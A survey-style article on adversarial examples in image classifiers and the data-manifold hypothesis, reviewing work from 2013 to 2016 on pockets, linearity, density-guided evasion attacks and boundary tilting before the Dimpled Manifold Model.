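# Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples: What Was Argued and Shown Before the Dimpled Manifold Model

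## Adversarial examples and the idea of a data manifold

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a classifier may correctly label a photograph as a cat but label a barely altered copy as guacamole, even though a person sees the same cat in both. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this weakness in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and Battista Biggio's group demonstrated it independently the same year. Researchers have worked on the problem ever since, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that human vision remains far more robust than any neural network.

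Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. One family of explanations holds that natural images fill only a thin surface inside the enormous space of possible images. On this view, training determines what the classifier does on that surface but constrains it poorly just off the surface. Stating this idea precisely and testing it requires some geometry.

### Perturbations, norms and attacks

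To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This space is called the input space, and n stands for its dimension. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, n is 784. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, n is 150,528 at the usual image size. The classifier labels every point in the input space, including the vast majority that look like television static. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and it has n − 1 dimensions.

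A perturbation, δ, is the change that an attacker adds to an image x. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label while the size of δ stays within some limit ε. The two most common measures of size, or norms, are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 norm is straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the most common limit is 8/255 in L-infinity, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If every value changes by that full amount, the L2 length of the perturbation is about 1.74, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a sizeable L2 distance.

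Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value on the classifier's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and pulls the total perturbation back whenever it exceeds ε. A better attack might succeed where an earlier one failed, so published robustness figures are upper limits unless someone has proved otherwise.

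The choice of norm also affects the direction of the perturbation. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out that an L-infinity attack changes even irrelevant background pixels by the full ε, so the perturbation looks like uniform noise. An L2 attack keeps the proportions of the gradient and mostly changes the object and its edges.

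Adversarial training defends against these attacks by applying them to the training images as the network learns, and training it on the altered images with their correct labels. This makes networks more robust, but often somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth surface of any number of dimensions, such as a curve (one) or a sheet (two). Near any point of a k-dimensional manifold, k coordinates are enough to fix a position. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call k the intrinsic dimension, as opposed to the ambient dimension n of the surrounding space. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lie on or near a manifold with k far smaller than n.

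The dSprites dataset is a concrete example, because its makers constructed the surface explicitly. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses it as a standard case. Each greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The hearts differ from one another only in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Each heart image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but four numbers are enough to specify it, so the hearts lie on a four-dimensional surface. The surface closes into a loop along the rotation dimension, since a full turn brings the heart back to where it started. The squares and the ellipses have surfaces of their own. Brightening a single pixel in an empty corner of one image gives a point very close to the surface but not on it, because no choice of the four numbers produces that image.

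The case that photographs lie on a manifold is indirect, because we don't know the parameters that generate them. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations from a textbook by Goodfellow and others. A slight change of contrast or brightness turns one natural image into another, so natural images have other natural images near them. Pixel values drawn at random almost never form a recognizable picture.

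Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, warn that the word "manifold" is used loosely here. The set of natural images is not guaranteed to be smooth or to have the same dimension everywhere, and its dimension probably does vary. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, model image data as several disconnected manifolds. According to the summary in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), images of the same class seem to be connected to each other and separate from those of other classes. The estimated dimension also varies between classes, so using a single k for a whole dataset is a simplification.

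### How many dimensions image datasets have

Without dials to count, researchers estimate k from distances. On a k-dimensional surface with evenly spread data, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows like r to the power k. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. Pope and colleagues used an estimator built on this fact. For each image they measured the distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ to its m nearest neighbours and computed

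k̂ = 1 / [ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ log(Tₘ/Tⱼ) ], summing over j = 1, …, m − 1.

They then averaged the inverses of these values over the dataset and inverted the result. If the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. A high estimate is appropriate here because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge. With 3 to 20 neighbours, they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

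These numbers are less reliable than they look. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures from an image generator, whose output can have no more dimensions than the number of random inputs they left free. With ten free inputs, the estimate was close to ten. With 64, it was between 20 and 32, and with 128 it was almost the same as with 64. They also added noise to CIFAR-10 that raised its dimension to at least 2,560, but the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. They attributed the shortfall to having too few samples. The result also depends on the estimator, since three others that they tried on CIFAR-10 gave 7, 11 and 96.

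A different approach gives much larger figures. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the model's correction to a slightly noisy image points almost straight back to the manifold. They collected many of these corrections around one image and counted the independent directions among them, which gave the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold. They then subtracted that number from n to get k. For MNIST they found 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, against 13 or 14 from the neighbour-distance method. On two artificial image sets with exactly 100 dimensions, their method returned 100 and 98, while the neighbour-distance method returned 34 to 40. The low figures for real photographs are therefore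 probably too low, by an unknown amount.

Newer estimates still differ. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimated 16 to 34 dimensions for two classes of CIFAR-10 and 21 to 59 for two classes of ImageNet, depending on the variant of their method. For one of the ImageNet classes, photographs of koalas, just standardising the contrast of each image raised one variant's estimate from 25 to 72. The estimates cannot be checked because the true dimension is unknown, as Kamkari and colleagues (2024) note in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*. In all the estimates, k is much smaller than n.

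### Along the surface and away from it

The tangent space at a point of a manifold is the flat k-dimensional space that just touches the manifold there, as a sheet of card touches a ball. Its directions are the ways to move while staying on the manifold, at least for a short distance. For a dSprites heart, they are the four tiny changes to the image that come from resizing the heart, rotating it, or shifting it horizontally or vertically. The remaining n − k directions, called normal directions, are perpendicular to the tangent space, and their number is the codimension. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) was the first paper to investigate the role of codimension in adversarial examples. The hearts have codimension 4,092. The estimates above put the codimension of CIFAR-10 between 2,976 and 3,065, so the disagreement over k makes little difference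 here.

Any perturbation splits into an on-manifold part, its projection onto the tangent space, and an off-manifold part, which is whatever remains. The two are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up:

‖δ‖² = ‖δ_on‖² + ‖δ_off‖².

Dividing these by ‖δ‖² gives two shares that sum to one. Real perturbations nearly always have some of both, so being "off the manifold" is a matter of degree, and one needs to know how large an off-manifold share would be surprising.

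### The random baseline

The obvious comparison is with a direction that nobody chose. Take a vector r whose n coordinates are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and divide it by its length to get a direction u. This procedure favours no direction over any other, so one may rotate the axes until the first k of them span the tangent space. The on-manifold share of u is then

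S = u₁² + … + u_k².

The squares of u's n coordinates sum to 1 because u has length 1. The coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square has mean 1/n. The mean of S is therefore exactly k/n.

Shamir and colleagues used a 128-dimensional manifold for CIFAR-10, so k/n is 128/3,072, or about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point around that value. A random direction makes an angle of about 78 degrees with such a surface. Almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions relative to the space around it, because almost all the available directions lead away from it.

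Shamir and colleagues state the baseline as a ratio of lengths, ‖u‖/‖u_on‖, and give √(n/k), here 4.9, as an upper bound on its mean. It is actually a lower bound, but for CIFAR-10 the mean exceeds it by less than one percent.

Suppose an experiment finds that 96 percent of the squared length of adversarial perturbations lies off this 128-dimensional surface. This is not evidence of a tendency to point off the manifold, because chance alone would give the same result. Evidence of that tendency requires an on-manifold share clearly below k/n, and a share above k/n points to the opposite tendency. Several published measurements need to be checked against k/n.

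The k in the baseline has to be the dimension of the subspace onto which the experimenter projects, and this can be far from any estimate for the data. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into k numbers and rebuilds it from them, and they set k themselves:

| Dataset | n | Estimates of k given above | k in the autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues | Baseline k/n for the autoencoder |
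|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 152 | 16 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 7 to 96 | 128 | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 21 to 59 | 3,584 | 2.4% |

They acknowledge that their approximation may overestimate k. If it does, some of the directions they treat as on-manifold in their measurements lead off the manifold.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of adversarial examples and manifolds often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

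The weakest claim, which doesn't involve manifolds, is that the decision boundary passes close to the data. The straight line from a correctly labelled image to its adversarial copy has to cross the boundary, so every successful attack with a small perturbation shows that the boundary is near that image.

The off-manifold claim is that adversarial examples lie close to the data manifold but not on it. A nearby decision boundary does not imply this, because the boundary could cut through the manifold. An attacker could then reach the boundary by moving along the manifold, and the adversarial example would be a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. Testing the claim requires knowing, at least approximately, where the manifold is and comparing the result with the random baseline.

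Khoury and Hadfield-Menell go further and explicitly claim that the low dimension of the data causes the vulnerability, calling high codimension "a key source of the pervasiveness of adversarial examples". Even a flawless demonstration that adversarial examples lie off the manifold would not establish this. If the data lie on a straight line in n dimensions, a classifier could use only the position along the line and ignore the other n − 1 coordinates. It would have no off-manifold adversarial examples, whether n is 2 or 150,528. Extra dimensions provide room for adversarial examples, but something must also make the classifier's output depend on directions in which the data never vary. The causal claim therefore needs an argument about training, or an experiment that changes the codimension and holds everything else fixed. There are also explanations that don't involve a manifold. Goodfellow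 and colleagues, for instance, attribute adversarial examples to the linear nature of neural networks.

The main papers in this line of work, with the explanations from 2013 and 2014 that came before it, are:

- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*
- 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*
- 2016: Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*
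- 2017 to 2018: the defences MagNet (Meng and Chen), Robust Manifold Defense (Jalal and colleagues) and Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues)
- 2018: Justin Gilmer and colleagues, *Adversarial Spheres*
- 2018: Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*
- 2019: David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*

Earlier work on adversarial examples and data manifolds led to the Dimpled Manifold Model of 2021. Shamir and colleagues proposed that a trained decision boundary lies close to the data manifold, with shallow dents around the training examples.

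## The first suggestions, 2013 to 2014: rare pockets, sparse regions and linearity

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces deliberate attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues altered spam emails to get them past linear filters. Those attackers could rewrite as much of an email as they liked. In 2013, researchers were surprised by how little they had to change an input to fool an otherwise accurate deep network.

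### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute:

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

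The loss is small when the network confidently gives the label l, and c sets how heavily to penalise distortion. They searched for a value of c that kept the perturbation small but still changed the label, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine.

They attacked several small networks trained on MNIST, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a car detector built on a network trained on ten million YouTube images. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, √(Σrᵢ²/n). The average distortion for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units was 0.058, which is an L2 length of about 1.6. For AlexNet it was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

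Larger random noise did much less damage, so the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice the adversarial distortion, caused no errors in the same MNIST network. Even when noise made the digits hard for a person to read, the network classified about half of them correctly.

Some of the adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not made for. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second half only 5.9 percent of the time. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size. So two networks with no training images in common were sensitive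 to some of the same directions.

### Pockets and the rational numbers

In their closing discussion, Szegedy and colleagues offered a "possible explanation" for how a network could be right on almost every test image and yet wrong so close to each of them. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They added that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

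Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational number (one that can be written as a fraction of whole numbers). If the test numbers come from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing a rational one is zero, so the classifier is right with probability one. But the rationals are dense, so there is a misclassified number arbitrarily close to any number. The classifier gets √2 = 1.41421356… right and 1.414213 wrong, although they differ by less than a millionth. Cutting off √2 at a later decimal place gives a misclassified number that is even closer.

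A classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still make errors arbitrarily near every point, because a dense set of errors with probability zero would not affect the measured error rate. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University made the same observation in November 2014, according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, though the presenter wished "good luck" to anyone trying to prove that such a set existed.

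The analogy cannot be literally true of an ordinary network. A network made of piecewise-linear units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with one label. If the wrongly labelled regions came arbitrarily close to every point, they would fill the whole space except for their edges, and the network would be wrong almost everywhere. A looser version is possible. Suppose a classifier on the real line is wrong only within half a millionth of each multiple of 0.01. It errs on one number in 10,000, yet no number is more than 0.005 from an error. Tanay and Griffin's objection also applies to this version, because it doesn't explain why training would produce anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the high non-linearity of deep networks made it possible.

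The pocket explanation can be tested, because it predicts that random noise should repair adversarial examples. Adding noise to a rational number almost certainly gives an irrational one, and even in the looser version a little noise nearly always moves a number out of its pocket. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested this on MNIST, initially assuming that the network's "blind spots" were small and localised. For a convolutional network, noise in the input and hidden layers repaired somewhat more than 35 percent of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. No amount of noise brought the error rate on adversarial examples down to the rate on clean images. They concluded that the blind spots were relatively large and locally continuous.

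Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, ran a larger version of the test. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added noise to each image 100 times at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to escape the adversarial regions completely. The original images were even more stable under noise.

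These experiments are strong evidence against tiny pockets, but weaker evidence about how thick the adversarial regions are. Noise is spread across all n input dimensions. In the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle used, n was 146,523, so noise as long as the adversarial perturbation typically moves the image only about 1/383 of that length along any one direction. An adversarial image could therefore stay adversarial under a lot of noise even if the region around it were quite thin in the direction of the boundary.

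### Which manifold the pockets were in

Later papers often credit the 2013 paper with the off-manifold claim. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) cite it in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* for what they call the "off-manifold assumption". *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the idea of pockets in the "data manifold". It also describes the rational numbers as not dense, which reverses the analogy. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes the pockets as filling the whole image space.

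Szegedy and colleagues originally described their search as a way to traverse "the manifold represented by the network", and adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in that manifold. They did not define the manifold, but the surrounding passage discusses the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network learns, so they most likely meant the surface that this function traces out over the input space. On that reading, every possible input, including television static, has a point on the surface, so an adversarial example could not be off it.

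The rational-numbers analogy does not support the off-manifold claim either. Its test numbers come from the whole real line, so the codimension is zero and no direction leads off the data. The errors are rare points among the data, which would correspond to natural images that almost never occur. An analogy for the off-manifold claim would need a space with at least one more dimension than the data. For example, the data could lie along a line in a plane, with errors just above and below the line.

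The text supports only the claim that adversarial examples are improbable under the data distribution and hard to find by random sampling. Both points off a data manifold and rare points on it would fit that description. Later researchers added the off-manifold interpretation.

### Attacks that wander into empty regions

Computer security research from the same year expresses much more clearly the idea that training constrains a classifier poorly where there are no data. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass as legitimate. Their classifier computes a score g(x) and labels a file malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious example x⁰ and uses gradient descent to make g(x) as low as possible while staying within a maximum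 distance of x⁰.

g carries no information about where data are common, so following its gradient can lead into regions where the density of the data, p(x), is close to zero. Training penalises errors on the data, so it hardly constrains g in those regions. The attacker may get stuck there on a flat stretch where g is still positive. If the attacker uses an imitation of the classifier, a low score there may also not match the real classifier's score.

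Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples. The attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/N) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over N legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum is thus an estimate, up to a scaling factor, of how common legitimate data are around x. With λ = 0 the attacker only lowers the score. A larger λ pulls the altered point more strongly towards populated regions, which Biggio and colleagues called mimicry.

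They illustrated the difference by altering an MNIST "3" to make a linear classifier label it a "7". They allowed a total change equal to switching about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the classifier labeled the image a 7 even though it barely resembled one. With λ = 10, the attack produced a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7. The perturbations were visible, so these images are not adversarial examples in the sense that Szegedy and colleagues made standard.

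The density term changed how well attacks worked against detectors for malicious PDF files, which used counts of about 100 keywords. Without it (λ = 0), adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because g was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so for many files the gradient gave no useful direction. The density term provided one, and attacks on neural networks then succeeded far more often. Against the linear detector, the term made the attack less efficient because a straight path was already available.

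Biggio and colleagues started from the same premise as later manifold explanations but drew a different conclusion. They considered empty regions risky for the attacker, because the classifier's behaviour there was unpredictable, and their best attacks moved towards the data. They also saw empty regions as a weakness in the classifier, and suggested penalising classifiers for "blind spots", regions of low p(x) that the classifier labels as legitimate. But they did not claim that successful attacks generally end up in such regions.

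### The linear explanation

The main rival explanation came a year later and needs no manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get w·x. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. To raise the total as much as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, so the perturbation is ε·sign(w). The change in the total is

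w·(ε·sign(w)) = ε·Σ|wᵢ| = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The largest change to any one pixel value is still ε, however many there are, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has magnitude m = 0.01 and each pixel value changes by ε = 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, each change contributes only about 0.0003 to the weighted sum, but together they shift it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about εm√n, or 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 55. This explains why random noise has little effect without assuming that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets.

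Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, because designers favour nearly linear units that make networks easier to train. If so, a single FGSM step should be enough to fool them. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, to 89.4 percent on MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87 percent of images at ε = 0.1.

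The linear view also explained transfer better than pockets did. If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets scattered through space, there would be little reason to expect separately trained networks to have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over wide, continuous ranges of ε. They proposed that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and so share vulnerable directions. To test this, they gave a linear classifier adversarial examples made for the maxout network. When both were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6 percent of the time. The corresponding figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear.

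This is good evidence that deep networks are linear enough over short distances for a one-step attack to work, but weaker evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. The formula takes the weights as given and does not explain why training produces weights that make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Tanay and Griffin later objected that w·x grows with n just as the change does. The formula also does not show whether ε·sign(w) points along the data manifold or away from it, and a nearly linear network could also have off-manifold adversarial examples.

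### A "thin manifold" without measurements

Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to the off-manifold claim than Szegedy and colleagues had. They compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing façade that fails at points that are improbable under the data distribution. They also wrote that correct classifications occur "only on a thin manifold where x occurs in the data".

Their evidence for the thin manifold was indirect. They plotted the network's outputs along a single line through an image of a 4. They also tested the maxout network on 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, and it assigned more than 50 percent probability to some digit 98 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the pixel values in such noise fall outside the 0-to-1 range of real MNIST images, so the test measures the network's behavior very far from the data, whereas adversarial examples are close to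 it.

They also tested whether a model that learns what real data look like would be confident only on real data, a hypothesis that bears on the manifold idea. They attacked a generative model trained both to represent the distribution of the images and to classify them. It misclassified only 0.88 percent of ordinary MNIST test images but 97.5 percent of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25. Learning the data distribution was therefore not enough by itself, though they acknowledged that testing one such model cannot rule out the hypothesis.

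By the end of 2014, nobody in this line of work had estimated a data manifold and measured how far adversarial examples lay from it. Nobody had split a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts either, so there was no measurement to compare with the random baseline k/n. The density term of Biggio and colleagues measured closeness to individual legitimate examples rather than to an estimated manifold, and they used it to steer the attack.

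Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to turn noisy MNIST digits back into clean ones, without showing it any adversarial examples. When they passed adversarial digits through it, the error rate of one network fell from 99.9 to 5 percent. This could have happened because the adversarial digits lay off the manifold and the autoencoder pulled them back, or because the autoencoder smoothed away fine-grained noise. The distance it moved each image might have helped distinguish these explanations, but Gu and Rigazio reported only error rates. They also found that an autoencoder was a poor defence, because attacking it and the classifier together as one network took smaller perturbations than attacking the classifier alone.

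## Boundary tilting in linear classifiers (Tanay and Griffin, 2016)

Tanay and Griffin gave an early explicit account of where the decision boundary lies relative to the data. They argued that a classifier is vulnerable if its boundary passes close to the data manifold, which they called the "submanifold of sampled data". A boundary has to separate the classes where there are data, but it also extends into the surrounding space, where nothing in the data prevents it from running almost alongside the manifold.

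A sheet of paper with cats on the left half and dogs on the right can illustrate boundary tilting. An upright wall on the line between them separates the cats from the dogs and is far from most of the animals. If the wall tilts about that line until it is almost flat, it still meets the paper along the same line, so every cat and dog keeps its label. But the wall now passes just above one half of the sheet and just below the other, so a tiny step off the paper is enough to cross it. In three dimensions, a random step of that size would often cross the wall, but in thousands of dimensions it rarely would, because so little of the step points towards the wall.

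### Objections to the linear explanation

In the linear explanation, the change that an attacker can make to a weighted sum w·x grows with the number of pixels n. Tanay and Griffin objected that w·x grows too. If a larger image has the same kinds of pixel values and weights as a smaller one, both grow in proportion, so the attacker gains nothing. This is true of an enlarged copy of an image, where every term in the sum repeats. This is less obvious for a sum whose terms largely cancel, because such a sum grows more slowly than n.

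They tested the argument on MNIST 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, raising n from 784 to 40,000. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 percent. To make them misclassify 99 percent of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the L2 length grows in proportion to image width. Dividing by the widths, 28 and 200, gives a typical change per pixel of about 0.16 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered digits looked much the same at both sizes.

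Tanay later co-authored an experiment that limits this result. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) also enlarged MNIST digits and attacked a linear model with FGSM at ε = 0.1. At the original size, the model still classified 53.9 percent of the digits correctly under attack. Doubling the width cut this to about 18 percent, and tripling it to about 5 percent. They then retrained the models with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and set its strength according to the image size. Accuracy under attack stayed within 4 percent of its original level at every size. They concluded that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent relationship. But without regularisation (any penalty that keeps a model simple, such as weight decay), larger images did make the model more vulnerable.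 *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) had already proved that the vulnerability of common neural networks before training grows with the square root of n.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the noise and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey, which a person would also see. The authors admitted that the problem is very artificial, but it refutes the claim that a linear classifier with many inputs must have adversarial examples.

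Their remaining objection was that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST look different from those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while the GoogLeNet ones are invisible and look like random noise. So the weakness of linear classifiers on MNIST may not be the one that needs explaining.

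### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin wanted a measure of vulnerability that did not depend on choosing a maximum perturbation size. They started from the reflection of an image in the decision boundary. Take a linear classifier with a weight vector c of length 1 and an offset c₀. The signed distance of an image x from the boundary is d(x) = x·c + c₀, and the sign determines the label. The mirror image of x is

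m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

The mirror image of x is as far from the boundary as x, on the other side, so the classifier gives it the opposite label with the same confidence. The mirror image of a 3 is an adversarial example if it still looks like a 3. If it looks like a real 7, the classifier has learned a real difference between the digits. Under the paper's strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. The half-noise problem meets this condition, because reflection turns the black half white and leaves the noise unchanged.

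The benchmark is the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an image with the average images of the two classes, i and j, and picks the class whose average is closer. Its boundary cuts the line between i and j in half at a right angle, so the mirror image of i across it is j. This is the only flat boundary that could meet the strict condition.

For other boundaries, Tanay and Griffin defined the strength of the adversarial examples as

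s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength s is zero when the average image of one class reflects onto the average of the other, and it approaches a right angle when reflection hardly moves the average image. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between i and j, s equals the angle δ between c and the line from i to j, which Tanay and Griffin called the deviation angle. With the origin at that midpoint, the distance from i to the boundary is ‖i‖cos δ, so i is 2‖i‖cos δ from its mirror image m(i). The points i, j and m(i) are equally far from the origin, so they lie on a circle whose diameter is the line from i to j, and their triangle has a right angle at m(i). The side from m(i) to j is therefore 2‖i‖sin δ long. Dividing this by the distance from i to m(i) gives tan δ, so s = δ.

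Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, later put this more simply. With equally many images in each class, the average distance from the images to the boundary is

½‖j − i‖ cos δ,

where misclassified images count as negative distances. A deviation of 60 degrees halves the average distance that the nearest-centroid boundary achieves, and 89 degrees leaves less than 2 percent of it.

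### Tilting at almost no cost in accuracy

A large deviation angle would matter less if it always ruined the classifier. Tanay and Griffin proved that it need not. Suppose z is a direction in which the data hardly vary, and p is a direction perpendicular to it that separates the classes. A boundary tilted towards z by an angle θ has the weight vector

c = cos θ · p + sin θ · z.

If the data do not vary along z, tilting the boundary (with the offset adjusted to match) multiplies every image's signed distance from it by the same positive number. The boundary can therefore get as close to the data as one likes without changing any image's predicted label.

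If the data vary slightly along z, some labels change. For data that follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_p and σ_z along the two directions, tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ relabels a share of the data equal to

(1/π) · [ arctan( (σ_z/σ_p) tan θ₂ ) − arctan( (σ_z/σ_p) tan θ₁ ) ].

Tanay and Griffin worked this out for variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶ and a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees. The ratio of standard deviations is 0.001. The tangents of the two angles are 0.158 and 6.314, so the arctangents are about 0.00016 and 0.00631. Their difference divided by π is 0.00196, so the tilt relabels only 0.2 percent of the data. Meanwhile the typical distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of more than six. Larger tilts in the same example show where the price starts to rise:

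| Tilt | Share of data relabelled since 9 degrees | Typical distance to the boundary (upright = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | – | 0.99 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.017 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.002 |

Low-variance directions are not quite the same as directions that lead off the manifold. Variance is measured over the whole dataset, whereas the directions that leave a curved manifold differ from point to point. Data spread evenly around a circle in a plane have codimension one, yet they vary equally in every direction of the plane, so a straight boundary cannot tilt without changing how it classifies some of them. The two kinds of direction coincide only when the manifold is flat. Image datasets have many directions of very low variance, so the theorem applies to them, but it does not depend on the data lying on a manifold.

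The theorem also says only that a vulnerable boundary exists alongside every good one. It leaves open why training would choose the vulnerable one.

### Overfitting as the cause of tilt

Tanay and Griffin's answer was overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data. They returned to the half-noise problem and replaced 5 percent of the images in each class with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5 percent error on new images. An SVM that tolerated some training errors stayed close to the nearest-centroid boundary, with a deviation of 0.032 of a right angle. They then trained an SVM to classify every training image correctly. Using the 10,000 pixel values, it found a direction that happened to separate the 500 noise images, and its deviation rose to 0.97 of a right angle. Although this SVM was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely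 visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet.

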